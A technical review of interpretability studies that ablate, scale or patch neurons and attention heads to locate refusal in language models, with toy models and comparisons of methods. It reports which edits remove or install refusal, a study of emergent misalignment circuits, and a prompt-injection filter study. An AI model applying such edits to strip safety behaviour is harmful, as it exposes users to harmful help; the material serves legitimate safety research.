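Ahmad and colleagues write $\lambda$ for the dose, but we use $\delta$ to avoid confusion with the strength of an inhibitor. A dose of +1 leaves the activation unchanged, and a dose of −1 replaces it with the partner's activation, as an ordinary patch does. At 0 the activation is halfway between the two, so it carries no information about which of the two prompts the model was given.

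Suppose a neuron's activation is 4 on a harmful prompt and 2 on its harmless partner, so the midpoint is 3 and $\Delta$ is −2. Setting the activation to 3 gives a dose of 0, and setting it to 2, the harmless value, gives −1. Setting it to 0 gives 2 × 3 / (−2) = −3, far beyond the dose at the harmless value.

The formula also gives the dose for an inhibitor of strength $\lambda$:

$$\delta = 1 + \frac{2\lambda\,a(x)}{\Delta}.$$

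For this neuron, halving the output gives a dose of −1, the same as a patch. For a neuron with activations of 4 and 0, halving the output gives a dose of 0 and blocking it gives −1. For one with activations of 5 and 4.9, reducing the output by 1% gives a dose of 0 and blocking it gives −99. Applying one inhibitor at the same strength to every neuron therefore gives them very different doses.

Mean ablation over a balanced reference set gives a dose of 0 on average, but Ahmad and colleagues measured doses of magnitude up to 5.1 on pairs with a small contrast. Resampling from a balanced set is roughly equivalent to choosing at random, with equal odds, between a dose of +1, which changes nothing, and −1, which is a full swap.

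Ahmad and colleagues tested what a dose does further along in the network by having models classify factual statements as true or false. Each true statement was paired with a false one that differed only in the fact it asserted. The score was the difference between the average logits of the words for the correct and incorrect answers. In each of four models with 7 to 9 billion weights, they found one or two core neurons that accounted for 53–57% of the total effect on this score.

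They then held the core neurons at different doses and measured how much each of a set of later components contributed to the correct answer. They did this by replacing the later component's activation with its value on the partner prompt, where the core neurons had the mirror-image dose, and recording how far the score fell. The contribution turned out to follow a straight line:

$$E(\delta) = E_0 + \gamma\,\delta,$$

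where $E_0$ is what the component contributes when the core neurons are neutral, and $\gamma$ is how strongly it responds to them. Of the 81 later components tested, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. Ahmad and colleagues call the 16 with a positive slope relays, because they pass the core neurons' signal on. The 52 with a negative slope are counterweights, which push against it.

Suppose a counterweight has $E_0 = 0$ and $\gamma = -1$. In the unaltered model the dose is +1, so the component lowers the score by 1. If an ablation gives the core neurons a dose of 0, the component contributes 0. Its contribution has risen by 1 because there is no longer a signal for it to oppose, though it may look as if the component is compensating for the ablation. Ahmad and colleagues argue that much of what researchers call self-repair is this kind of release.

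There is good evidence for the straight line between doses of +1 and −1. Ahmad and colleagues fitted each line at doses of +1, 0 and −1, then tested the doses in between, and the typical error was 9% of the component's range. In GPT-2 small, on the task of choosing the right name, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach followed the same rule, and all seven were counterweights. But the responses flatten out beyond a dose of −1, which is a problem because zero ablation often falls there. The 52 to 16 split is also weak evidence about networks in general, because Ahmad and colleagues chose components whose outputs promote or suppress words such as "true" and "lie".

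They did not test refusal, but they conjecture that standing counterweights could be responsible when a model partly recovers after someone ablates a direction linked to refusal. A component that switches on only after the ablation would contradict this, and they say their results don't rule one out. They also measured only one word at one position, so it is unclear how the rule would apply to a written answer.

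### Three neurons

An invented model with three neurons shows what the choice of value does to a ranking. Its refusal gap is

$$F = -5.6 + a_1 + a_2 - a_3.$$

On a harmful prompt the activations are 4, 5 and 1, so the gap is 2.4 and the model refuses. On the matched harmless prompt they are 0, 5 and 1, so the gap is −1.6 and it complies. Only neuron 1 distinguishes the two prompts. Neuron 2 might be one that responds to any request and makes "I" a likelier first word. The table gives the gap on the harmful prompt after altering one neuron at a time:

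| Alteration | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero its output (effect block) | −1.6 | −2.6 | 3.4 |
| Halve its output (inhibitor) | 0.4 | −0.1 | 2.9 |
| Patch in its value from the harmless prompt | −1.6 | 2.4 | 2.4 |

Blocking ranks neuron 2 first, although that neuron's activation is the same on both prompts. The inhibitor does worse if the experimenter counts only killed mutants, because neuron 2's mutant complies while neuron 1's still refuses. Patching identifies only neuron 1.

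The ranking from blocking correctly identifies neuron 2 as necessary for this model to refuse. But neuron 2 doesn't detect harm, just as the battery in a fire alarm is necessary but doesn't detect smoke. The standard operators use no second prompt, so they measure a neuron's activity, weighted by its influence on the gap, and not how much that activity differs between harmful and harmless requests. Khemais's theorem on patching and ablation makes the same distinction.

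Liu and colleagues' results suggest that a real model can behave much like this sum. They predicted the effect of blocking their set of neurons by multiplying each neuron's activation on the original prompt by its constant $\beta$ and adding the products. In Qwen3-4B, the measured change in the linear form of the gap was within 3.7% of the prediction. In Llama-3.2-3B, it was 11–37% larger than predicted, depending on how many neurons they blocked. They had used contrast to pick the neurons, but the neurons' activation levels on a single prompt predicted the effect of blocking them.

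Larger differences between the methods also occur outside toy models. *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation* (2026), a companion to Khemais's paper, compared patching with zero ablation on the same circuit in a pretrained model. The sizes of the two effects differed by at least 0.224 in all five cases, and by as much as 0.852, on a scale where 1 is full recovery by patching. Some of this difference is expected because the patches altered one prompt of each pair and the ablations the other.

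The choice of ablation method matters less when the experimenter already has good candidate neurons. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) used an attribution score to select neurons for several kinds of task in Qwen2.5-32B, then replaced their activations with zero, with an average, or with values from an alternative input. With all three methods, ablating the neurons for one kind of task hurt that kind more than the others. This suggests that zeroing can help confirm a list of neurons, but it doesn't show that zeroing would have produced the list.

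### Can harmless prompts repair the ranking?

An obvious remedy is to run every mutant on matched harmless prompts too. Whether this works depends on what the experimenter records.

Counting changed answers doesn't distinguish neuron 1 from neuron 2 in the three-neuron model. Blocking neuron 1 leaves the harmless gap at −1.6, and blocking neuron 2 lowers it to −6.6, but the model already complied with the harmless request, so its answer stays the same in both cases. The score adapted from MUSE, which subtracts the share of changed harmless answers from the share of flipped refusals, therefore gives both neurons a perfect 1. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* reports the same kind of problem with accuracy. The model it studied already scored 0.0% on an arithmetic task, so no ablation could lower the score, and the task could not be used as evidence that the heads were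 irrelevant to arithmetic.

Recording the gap works much better. Blocking neuron 1 lowers the gap by 4 on the harmful prompt and by 0 on the harmless one, a difference of 4. For neuron 2 the falls are 5 and 5, and for neuron 3 the gap rises by 1 on both prompts, so both differences are 0. These are exactly the effects of patching. If contributions simply add up, this always happens, because the falls on a harmful prompt $A$ and a harmless prompt $B$ differ by

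$$\beta\,a(A) - \beta\,a(B) = \beta\,\big(a(A) - a(B)\big).$$

An inhibitor multiplies every difference by $\lambda$ and leaves the ranking unchanged. The prompts wouldn't need to come in pairs, since the difference between two averages has the same form, but matching them closely helps keep the topic constant.

Activation inverse doesn't fit this pattern. If neuron 1 outputs 0 on the harmless prompt because its sum is −3, the operator changes that output to 3 and raises the harmless gap to 1.4. The model then refuses a harmless request, and the difference for neuron 1 becomes 7. This difference depends partly on how far below zero the sum was, which had no effect on the original model.

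The repair also fails when one component controls how much another one matters. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 5 on both prompts, and a later head passes on all of its output when the request is harmful but only a fifth when it is harmless. With a constant of −2, the gap is 3 on the harmful prompt and −1 on the harmless one. Blocking the neuron lowers the gap by 5 and 1 respectively, a difference of 4, but patching the neuron has no effect because its activation is the same on both prompts. The refusal does depend on the neuron's output, but the difference between the prompts comes from the head. Comparing the two falls can't separate these roles, so a high score still has to be checked by patching.

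Another operator could use the harmless prompts directly. It would set a neuron's outgoing weights to zero and add a constant to the layer's output, equal to the neuron's average activation on harmless prompts times its old outgoing weights. In the three-neuron model, this reproduces the patching row of the table. This operator is mean ablation done as a weight edit. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* used a similar replacement, the average over altered prompts, to check its results from zero ablation. But a constant in the weights applies at every token. If a neuron is usually active only at the end of a request, the edit would also add its final value at all the tokens where it is usually inactive.

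Two ordinary runs, without any of these mutants, are enough to rank every neuron by its direct contribution, $\beta$ times its contrast. Liu and colleagues rank neurons this way, using the difference between a harmful prompt and an altered version of it. The mutants are worth the extra computation only for effects that pass through later components.

Liu and colleagues compared this contrast ranking with one based on each neuron's activation times the slope of the gap, which estimates the effect of zeroing the neuron. They then blocked the same number of top neurons from each list. Blocking neurons from the second list lowered the gap more in both Llama models, by 41.5% compared with 30.2% for the contrast ranking in Llama-3.1-8B. The contrast ranking gave the larger reduction in three of the four Qwen models, 61.2% compared with 45.1% in Qwen3-4B, and the two were nearly tied in the fourth.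 The Qwen results are unexpected because the effect of blocking depends on activation level, so the second ranking ought to have done better in every model.

The comparison doesn't isolate the difference between level and contrast, because the slope includes indirect effects and the contrast score excludes them. It also scores both lists by how far blocking lowers the gap on harmful prompts, and neuron 2 would score higher than neuron 1 on that measure.

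## What have weight edits and patching shown about where refusal sits?

As of December 2026, nobody seems to have published a study that uses the standard mutation operators to locate refusal in a language model. Current research on the operators has other aims. Ahmed and colleagues chose 11 of DeepCrime's operators to imitate common mistakes in training programs. *Hierarchical Fault Detection and Diagnosis for Transformer Architectures* (2026) plants faults in parts of a transformer, fine-tunes the faulty and clean models with the same random seeds, and uses a statistical test to decide which faults to keep. It records the part and layers each fault affects, but the experimenters chose those locations.

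*Deletion Is Not Substitution* (2026) is more directly about safety. It studies a filter that protects AI agents against prompt injection, meaning malicious instructions hidden in text that an agent reads. The mutation operators replace the verdicts of one stage of the filter, for example by making them all positive. If a benchmark doesn't distinguish such a mutant from the original, the stage's verdicts may not reach the output, they may carry no useful information, or the benchmark may be too weak. The same three explanations apply when a model still refuses after one of its neurons is mutated. But the experimenters already knew where the stage was, so they didn't have to locate it.

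The closest evidence on refusal comes from interpretability researchers, who often zero or scale weights. They don't call the results mutants, even when the edit is the same as the mutation operator neuron effect block. Some also patched the components they edited, so readers can compare the two methods.

By the end of 2024, researchers had several answers to where refusal sits. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* found that erasing one direction from the residual stream stopped 13 models from refusing harmful requests, and that adding it made them refuse harmless ones. In *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) copied the activations of about 20,000 neurons, or 3–6% of the total, from a model with safety training into a version without it. This raised the second model's safety score to over 90% of the first's, while copying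 random neurons from the same layers had no effect. Other researchers removed much of a model's safety training by pruning a small set of weights. Liu and colleagues note that ablating a single attention head in Llama 2 raised the success rate of harmful requests from 4% to 64%. These findings don't necessarily conflict, since heads and neurons can both write along the same direction, but they left open which unit to look for.

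### Fifty neurons and a change of wording

Perturbation probing, published by Liu and colleagues in April 2026, is one of the most detailed attempts to trace refusal to single neurons. They ran Qwen3-4B on 16 harmful prompts and on copies that make the key word harder to recognise, and ranked all 350,208 feed-forward neurons by how much each directly changed the refusal gap between the two versions. The top 50, or 0.014% of the total, all lie in the last fifth of the network. The altered copies still ask for the same harmful thing, so this contrast favours neurons that react to a familiar keyword, which isn't quite the same as reacting to harm.

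Zeroing and patching gave similar results for this set of neurons. Zeroing the neurons' outgoing weights lowered the gap by 64%, while zeroing 50 random neurons in the same layers changed it by 0.2%. Patching the neurons' harmful activations into harmless prompts accounted for 89.5% of the difference in the gap. On 200 harmful prompts not used to choose the neurons, zeroing still lowered the gap by 57%. When Liu and colleagues chose 50 neurons separately from each half of a set of prompts, 47 were the same.

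The written answers changed in a different way. In this experiment, zeroing the neurons changed the format of about 80% of them. Many warnings replaced stock refusals, 3 of the 520 answers were compliant, and in 96 cases the model hedged in a way that was hard to classify.

A tester would find about 416 changed answers out of 520 by counting any change in format, but only 3 by counting just harmful help. The first count would lead the tester to conclude that refusal sits in these neurons, and the second that refusal barely depends on them. The second conclusion is closer to the truth, because the neurons mainly control how the model words a refusal. A mutant usually counts as killed if even one answer changes, so this one would be killed under either count, and we can learn very little about refusal from the kill alone.

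In an experiment on agreement with users' false claims, Liu and colleagues zeroed ten neurons in a smaller model, Qwen3.5-2B, and asked it to confirm that the capital of France is London. The model began by agreeing, then explained that London is the capital of the United Kingdom and Paris is the capital of France. Scored by its first token alone, this answer would count as a complete reversal, although the model still gave the right answer.

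Qwen3-4B still warned about harm even when Liu and colleagues zeroed ten times as many neurons. They conclude that refusal has layers: a thin template from safety training, then a more robust habit of warning about harm, then factual knowledge that no ablation they tried could remove. The claim about the template is well supported. The claim about robustness is harder to reconcile with another test in the same paper, in which a still larger ablation made the model comply with all 14 prompts it had refused. They also never generated answers with random neurons zeroed, because the random sets hardly moved the gap. This saved compute, but their own results show that the gap doesn't always predict the answers.

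### A top fifty always exists

The list of neurons is more reliable than their order within it. On the 200 new prompts, zeroing the top ten lowered the gap by only 1.8%, while zeroing the top twenty lowered it by 39.7%. It seems likelier that several of the most important neurons were in the second ten than that the neurons matter only in combination, because Liu and colleagues tested pairs of highly ranked neurons and found that their effects added up almost exactly. In a separate comparison with gradient methods, the paper reports a fall of 56.2% for ten neurons, which is hard to reconcile with 1.8%. The choice of prompts may explain some of the difference, but probably not all of it.

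The same ranking, applied to eight behaviours in Qwen3-4B, produced a top 50 neurons for each, as any ranking would. Zeroing those neurons had a large effect on only two behaviours, refusal and agreeing with false claims. It had no effect on the other six, which included recalling facts, writing code and choosing between English and Chinese. For these six, the top neurons' activations changed strongly with the prompt but had little influence on the output. This is good evidence that a contrast ranking needs a follow-up test by zeroing or patching.

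Refusal also varies by topic. A search on prompts about suicide found a set of neurons that shared about two thirds of its members with the general set but left out the general set's most important neuron. Zeroing the general set turned unclear answers into refusals on 7 of the 17 prompts about suicide. An average over all harmful prompts would hide this rise behind the fall in refusals on most topics.

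### Why Qwen, Llama and Gemma differ

Liu and colleagues compared model families by zeroing 50 neurons, chosen in the same way for each model. This lowered the refusal gap by 61% in Qwen3-4B and by 39% in both Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma-3-4B. In Gemma-2-9B it had no effect, however many neurons they zeroed.

They explain much of this variation with a ratio that takes a single run to compute:

$$\text{ratio} = \frac{|\text{contribution of the last feed-forward layer to the gap}|}{|\text{contribution already in the residual stream}|}.$$

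If the residual stream already contributes 10 to the gap when it reaches the last layer, and the feed-forward neurons there add 6, the ratio is 0.6. A high ratio suggests that these neurons still add a lot to the decision at the end, where zeroing them can interfere. Across 13 models, the ratio accounted for 81% of the variation in the effect of zeroing. It is a rough guide at best, though, because Llama-3.2-3B has a slightly higher ratio than Qwen3-4B (0.62 compared with 0.57) but a much smaller effect.

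Zeroing the neurons also affected the two models' answers differently. In the smaller behavioural test, it flipped 12 of 14 refusals in Qwen3-4B but only 5 of 12 in Llama-3.2-3B. A much larger ablation flipped all 12 in the Llama model but left about half of its answers degraded, sometimes into nonsense. Those flips are poor evidence about refusal, because the ablation had damaged the model's ability to write.

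Gemma 2 is harder to interpret. It rescales each layer's output before adding it to the residual stream, and Liu and colleagues warn that their ranking formula needs a correction for models that do this. According to them, neurons in earlier layers seem to carry a refusal signal, but attention cancels it before it reaches the output. The result of zero could therefore mean that no small set of neurons matters much in Gemma 2, or that Liu and colleagues zeroed the wrong ones.

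In contrast to the 3 compliant answers out of 520, *Targeted Neuron Modulation via Contrastive Pair Search* (Herring, Naviasky and Malhotra, 2026) found that zeroing 0.1% of feed-forward neurons cut refusal rates by more than half in six of eight Llama and Qwen models. Refusals were counted by keywords, which can mistake a warning for compliance, so some of the fall may be the same change of wording. But a separate rating by a language model also rose, by an average of 31% for Qwen and 6% for Llama.

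### Rows whose removal installs refusal

Eswar, Seth and colleagues (2026), in *Faithfulness to Refusal*, ran the reverse experiment, zeroing rows of a model's weight matrices to make it refuse more. Each row produces one number in a layer's output. A gated neuron has two rows of incoming weights, and zeroing either one silences it, just as neuron effect block does. In Llama-3.1-8B, about 78% of the top rows that one of their methods chose were incoming rows of gated neurons, so most of this experiment was neuron effect block applied to carefully chosen neurons.

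They compared seven methods for choosing rows, which they call selectors, on ordinary text. One chose rows at random, and three used simple quantities such as weight size or average activation. Two were attribution methods, which estimate how much each row contributes to a score. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) divides the score among components, working backwards layer by layer. Integrated gradients (IG) adds up the slope of the score along a path from a neutral input to the real one. The seventh combined the LRP and IG rankings.

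For refusal, they tested five of these selectors. The attribution methods looked for rows that promote compliance more strongly on harmful prompts than on matched harmless ones, with a penalty for rows that the model needs for ordinary text. In Llama-3.1-8B, zeroing the rows that LRP chose gave these refusal rates on harmful prompts, compared with the average of three random sets that had the same number of rows in each layer:

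| Topic | Rows chosen by LRP | Random rows in the same layers |
|---|---|---|
| Hate | 81% | 27% |
| Crime | 93% | 26% |
| Adult content | 50% | 4% |
| Medical | 77% | 0.3% |
| Legal | 56% | 0.5% |

The chosen rows clearly matter more than random ones at the same depth. For prompts about hate, zeroing them raised refusal by about 33 points from the unedited model's 49%. The lead over the control was larger, at 54 points, because zeroing random rows lowered refusal. For medical and legal prompts, Eswar and colleagues had to zero so many rows that the model could no longer do arithmetic. Zeroing random sets did similar damage, and a model that damaged may fail to refuse because it fails at most things. The comparison is therefore more convincing for hate and crime.

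Even there, the edit had side effects. Accuracy on a school mathematics test fell by 22–34 percentage points. The refusal rate on harmless prompts written to look harmful rose from 30% to 57–88%, although it stayed at 8% or below on the matched harmless prompts.

The model refuses more without these rows, so refusal does not depend on them. They behave like neuron 3 in the invented three-neuron model, whose removal raised the refusal gap. A tester who checked only whether the answers changed would group them with neurons that produce refusals, so testers have to record whether refusals increased or decreased.

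LRP and IG also chose largely different rows. For each model and topic, the shared rows made up only 3–6% of all the rows chosen by either method, so two lists of 100 rows would have about 6 to 11 in common. Yet both methods installed refusal, and neither was consistently better. IG did better in nine of ten comparisons on two small Llama models, and the two methods split the comparisons evenly on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. The average-activation selector ranked rows almost identically with 8 text samples as with 128, but zeroing the rows it chose cut refusals on the hate topic from 49% to 12%.

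Eswar and colleagues conclude that refusal sits in a "redundant subspace", meaning that editing any one of many sets of rows is enough to install it. They state that they don't claim their rows are necessary or unique. "Redundant" describes the possible edits well, but it may be misleading about the network. Removing either set of rows made the model refuse. If compliance had a backup, the remaining set would have kept the model compliant, so compliance with harmful requests seems to need many rows at once. The experiment doesn't show whether refusal itself has a backup.

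### From detecting harm to refusing

Chu and colleagues looked for a chain of components rather than a single list. They compared 51 pairs of prompts that differ by one word, such as "bomb" in one and "model" in the other, and defined three kinds of component. Detection heads attend more to the differing word when it is harmful. Refusal heads write along the direction that separates the model's refusals from its helpful answers. Safety neurons also write along this direction, but they are feed-forward neurons, so information about the harmful word reaches them only through attention heads.

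In all six models that Chu and colleagues studied, zeroing the detection heads or the safety neurons reduced how strongly the refusal heads wrote along this direction. Zeroing the same number of random components had little effect, but this control is weaker than it sounds. They drew the random components from anywhere else in the network, so some must have come after the refusal heads in the computation and could not have affected them. A fairer control would have matched the number of components zeroed in each layer.

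They then swapped only the detection heads' output between the two prompts of a pair. The second and third columns of this table show how much of the difference in the refusal heads' contribution each swap explained. The last two columns come from a separate experiment, in which Chu and colleagues zeroed the top components of all three kinds and measured the share of safe answers to prompts designed to defeat safety training:

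| Model | Harmful output into harmless run | Harmless output into harmful run | Safe answers before zeroing | Safe answers after the smallest ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 18.2% | 0.7% | 75% | 2% |
| Llama 2 | 65.5% | 30.3% | 54% | 40% |
| Mistral | 70.6% | 34.6% | 51% | 14% |
| Guanaco | 39.4% | 31.1% | 3% | 9% |
| Qwen2.5 | 51.5% | 31.3% | 29% | 7% |
| Qwen3 | 59.8% | 19.5% | 55% | 19% |

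In every model, inserting the harmful output had a larger effect than removing it. The detection heads can strongly activate the refusal heads, but other components seem to activate them too, which would explain why removal had less effect. Patching only harmless outputs into harmful runs would have made the detection heads look half as important or less in four of the six models, and almost irrelevant in Llama 3.

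Of the models tested, Llama 3 showed the largest effect from zeroing and the smallest from patching. Chu and colleagues suggest that this model has a more diffuse route from detection to refusal, but differences between the experiments could also explain the contrast. Patching changed only the detection heads, while the ablation also removed safety neurons and refusal heads. The patching experiment measured the refusal heads' activity on plain prompts, and the ablation experiment measured whole answers to adversarial ones. A proper comparison would zero and patch the same heads on the same prompts and use the same score.

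The ablation result for Guanaco is also almost uninformative, because the model gave safe answers to only 3% of the adversarial prompts before the ablation. Chu and colleagues report no random control for this experiment either. However, a safety classifier would probably count gibberish as safe, so broken text is unlikely to explain why the share of safe answers fell.

Chu and colleagues also amplified the same components by multiplying their outgoing weights by a factor above 1. When they used the best combination of components for each model, safe answers to adversarial prompts rose from 43% to about 70% on average, and accuracy on four standard benchmarks fell by 1.7%. Five of the six models also refused more harmless requests that look harmful. In Mistral, these refusals rose from 32% to 48%.

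This is fairly good evidence that the components can strengthen refusal, but it doesn't show that an unedited model needs them. In all six models, scaling the heads much further eventually reduced the number of safe answers, so a tester who tried only one strong setting could have concluded that the heads work against refusal.

To check that the heads respond to harm and not just to difficult or unusual prompts, Chu and colleagues measured their activity on several kinds of input in three models. Detection heads were roughly three to four times as active on harmful prompts as on harmless ones that look harmful. Refusal heads were less selective, and in Llama 2 their contribution along the refusal direction was 0.235 on harmful prompts and 0.148 on ordinary harmless ones. Much of any score based on their activity level, such as the effect of zeroing them, would therefore be unrelated to harm.

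### Different training, different components

Most of these studies start with a finished model. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, instead used three methods to train three base models to refuse, then used patching to see which components mattered. The first method trained the model to imitate good answers. The second added written reasoning about whether a request is safe. The third, ORPO, trained the model to prefer a good answer to a bad one.

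In Llama-3.1-8B, a late attention head had the largest effect after training by plain imitation, and it worked against refusal. After training with reasoning, the largest effect came from a late feed-forward layer that promoted refusal. After ORPO, the effect was spread over many feed-forward layers. In Qwen3-8B, feed-forward layers dominated under all three methods. Refusal can therefore depend on different components in two models with the same architecture and base weights. ORPO used 11,179 prompts and the other two methods used 20,000, so the data may explain some of the difference.

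In Gemma-2-9B trained with plain imitation or ORPO, nearly every tested component had a similar positive effect. The rankings were also unstable. Resampling the prompts gave a rank correlation of about 0.4 for these two methods, compared with 0.93 for training with reasoning. Small differences between prompts can easily reorder components that matter about equally, so a ranked list is probably the wrong way to describe refusal in such a model.

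Nguyen and colleagues also tried adding a refusal direction to the output of one highly ranked head at a time. This had little useful effect in Gemma. In Llama, steering with the head that patching had identified worked no better, because strong changes to it made the model repeat itself.

In their paper, they ran the same Gemma model twice on the same hardware, always taking the highest-scoring token, and 18 of 256 harmless prompts (7%) still changed from refusal to compliance. Anyone who counts killed mutants therefore has to measure this background rate, even without random sampling.

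### A second safety behaviour

Emergent misalignment occurs when training a model on a narrow kind of harmful data, such as bad medical advice, makes it misbehave on unrelated subjects. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) produced it by training three copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and advice about extreme sports, respectively. They then investigated whether the same attention heads were responsible in all three.

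For each copy, they found the average direction that separates misaligned answers from aligned ones. They patched the output of one head at a time from the misaligned copy into the original model, and ranked 368 heads by how far each patch moved the original in that direction. Three heads were in the top five for all three copies. Three random top-five lists would share about 0.001 heads on average.

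They tested each copy's top five heads in three ways. This table expresses each result as a share, calculated from the averages in the paper:

| Test of the top five heads | Medical | Finance | Sports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch them into the original model: share of the shift along the direction restored | 22% | 48% | 52% |
| Zero them in the misaligned copy: share of the added preference for misaligned answers removed | 23% | 50% | 38% |
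| Replace their output with the original model's: relative fall in misaligned answers | 41% | 75% | 73% |

In all three tests the heads matter, and they matter least in the medical copy. The last row is the most persuasive because it measures written answers. In the finance copy, for example, the share of misaligned answers fell from 51% to 13% with no loss of coherence. Haseeb and Tahir compared each set of chosen heads with ten random sets that had the same number of heads in each layer, and the chosen heads reduced misalignment more than any of the random sets did. In the medical copy, they reduced it by only about 11 percentage points more than the random average, with a 95% interval from 2 to 20.

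The heads at the three shared locations were also partly interchangeable. Haseeb and Tahir moved the heads' outputs from one copy to another and recovered between 59% and 119% of the heads' usual effect on the preference for misaligned answers. They did not test this with freely written answers, and the main experiment used only nine prompts. The heads may only relay a change that training made earlier in the network.

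### Where do the two methods agree?

Zeroing and patching agree best when researchers apply both to the same set of components in the same model, as with the 50 neurons in Qwen3-4B and the misalignment heads in Qwen2.5-3B. In both cases, though, the researchers chose the set with one score before testing it both ways. Both tests indicated that the set mattered, but they didn't show that each method would identify the same set independently. None of these studies zeroed and patched every component of one model to compare the two full rankings for refusal.

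Two of the studies also point to late layers, but this agreement comes partly from their methods. Liu and colleagues found neurons near the end of the network, using a score that counts only direct contributions to the first word. This favours late neurons because fewer layers follow that could change their output. Nguyen and colleagues patched layer by layer and saw the largest effects in late layers of all three models. They patched the whole residual stream, so a patch near the end includes everything earlier layers have computed. A late peak would therefore be likely even if refusal were determined much earlier. Chu and colleagues looked for heads that detect the harmful word and found them mainly in early and middle layers.

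The results differ most clearly for Gemma-2-9B. Liu and colleagues zeroed neurons in it without any effect on the gap, while Nguyen and colleagues found that patching almost any component they tested had a moderate effect. Both results could be right if refusal in this model is spread over many components, any of which can push towards it while the others compensate when it is disabled. The results could also differ because Liu's team altered single neurons and Nguyen's altered whole feed-forward layers and heads, or because Nguyen's team had trained its own versions of the model.

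Liu and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-7B before and after safety training and found that all the changes above their size threshold were in attention weights, and none were in the 50 neurons their method had picked out. They infer that training mostly changed attention so that it sends a refusal signal through existing neurons. *Localizing Safety Alignment*, by contrast, transferred refusal mainly by transplanting feed-forward weights from the middle of the network. The threshold could explain the conflict, because it would miss thousands of small changes to feed-forward weights that together have a large effect.

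## Why can a component matter although its mutant still refuses?

Suppose an engineer blocks an attention head and the mutant still refuses every harmful prompt in the test set. As in ordinary mutation testing, the head may be irrelevant or the tests may be too weak to reveal its effect. The head may also matter, but other components compensate when it is blocked.

A weak test is the easiest of these explanations to check. Recording the refusal gap can reveal a head that contributes without changing any answers, and new prompts can reveal one that matters only for certain topics. The engineer has to block the head together with other components to find out whether they compensate for its loss. If none of these tests shows an effect, the head is probably irrelevant, but they cannot prove it because nobody can run every prompt or block every combination of components.

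### Either head will do

An invented model has two heads, and either one is enough for a refusal. Each head outputs 1 on a harmful prompt and 0 on a harmless one, and the refusal gap depends on the larger output:

$$F = -3 + 6\max(h_1, h_2).$$

On a harmful prompt, the possible mutants are:

| Blocked | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | Gap | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 1 | 3 | Refuses |
| Head 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 | Refuses |
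| Head 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 | Refuses |
| Both heads | 0 | 0 | −3 | Complies |

Both single mutants survive, but the tests kill the double mutant, which software testers would call a higher-order mutant because it combines several mutations. Recording the gap doesn't help here, because it stays at exactly 3 when either head is missing. In Khemais's example of redundancy, by contrast, each single ablation lowered the score.

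Patching activations from a harmful run into a harmless one would find both heads, as with the two alarm buttons, but only because both are active in the unaltered model. If head 2 became active only after head 1 was removed, its activation in an ordinary harmful run would be 0, so patching would not find it.

Testing every double mutant takes a lot of computation. A model with 1,000 components has 1,000 single mutants of a given kind, but 499,500 pairs (1,000 × 999 / 2) and about 166 million groups of three. The feed-forward neurons of Qwen3-4B alone form about 61 billion pairs, so a practical search needs some clue about which components to combine.

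### How a network makes up for a loss

The best-known backups are in GPT-2 small, on the task of completing a sentence with the right name. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, traced this behaviour to a circuit of 26 attention heads. Three of them, the name movers, copy the right name to the output. Ablating all three at once reduced the model's preference for the right name by only 5%. The researchers then searched the ablated model for heads with a large direct effect on the output and identified eight backups. Four of these closely resembled the name movers, but one seemed to copy the subject of the clause, which in this task is the wrong name.

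Backups can arise without dropout, a training technique that randomly disables parts of a network. Wang and colleagues had guessed that dropout caused the backups they found, but McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found the same kind of compensation in a model with seven billion weights trained without it. They ablated one layer at a time by replacing its output with its output on another prompt, using 1,209 factual prompts. When they ablated an attention layer in the middle of the network, later components made up for about 70% of the drop in the top token's logit.

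Only part of this came from attention layers that began to contribute more. The rest came from late feed-forward layers that normally lower the logit of the model's top token, and lowered it less when the signal for that token was weaker. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) gives an example of this second process. An early component adds 1 to a logit, and a later one subtracts 0.7 in response. Ablating the early component removes both contributions, so the logit falls by 0.3 instead of 1, although no other component has taken over its function.

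Normalisation, the rescaling step before the logits, can have a similar effect. Suppose it divides the residual stream by its length, and two heads each add (2, 0) to a stream that otherwise contains (0, 3). The total is (4, 3), which has length 5. If the logit is the first number after rescaling, it is 4/5 = 0.8, and each head contributes 0.4. Without one head, the stream is (2, 3), which has length 3.6, and the logit is 0.55. The logit falls by only 0.25 because the other head still adds (2, 0), and dividing by a smaller length raises its contribution from 0.4 to 0.55.

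Compensation can even happen inside a single attention head. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) describes a head that divides its attention equally between two positions holding the same information. Attention weights must add up to 1, so suppressing one position moves its weight to the other, and the output stays the same. A request that mentions two weapons might create this situation for a head that attends to dangerous words. Edin and colleagues prove that the gradient for each position's attention score is also close to zero in such cases, so attribution patching could miss the components that determine where the head attends.

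### Ablate the primary heads first

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, July 2026) proposed a way to find backup components without trying every pair. The experimenter supplies a primary set of components already known to matter, and the method looks for others that become more important once that set is removed.

It compares four versions of the model on the same prompts. Let $z_0$ be the logits of the intact model, $z_u$ the logits after ablating a candidate $u$, $z_S$ the logits after ablating the primary set $S$, and $z_{S,u}$ the logits after ablating both. The score is

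$$\text{score}(u) = E(z_S - z_{S,u}) - E(z_0 - z_u).$$

The first term measures how much the candidate matters without the primary set, and the second how much it matters with the set in place. $E$ turns a change in the whole list of logits into a single number:

$$E(v) = \sum_t p_t\,(v_t - \bar v)^2, \qquad \bar v = \sum_t p_t v_t,$$

averaged over the prompts. Here $v_t$ is the change in token $t$'s logit, and $p_t$ is the probability that the intact model gives that token. This is the variance of the changes, with likely tokens counting for more. It is zero if all the logits rise by the same amount, as it should be, because that leaves the model's choice unaffected.

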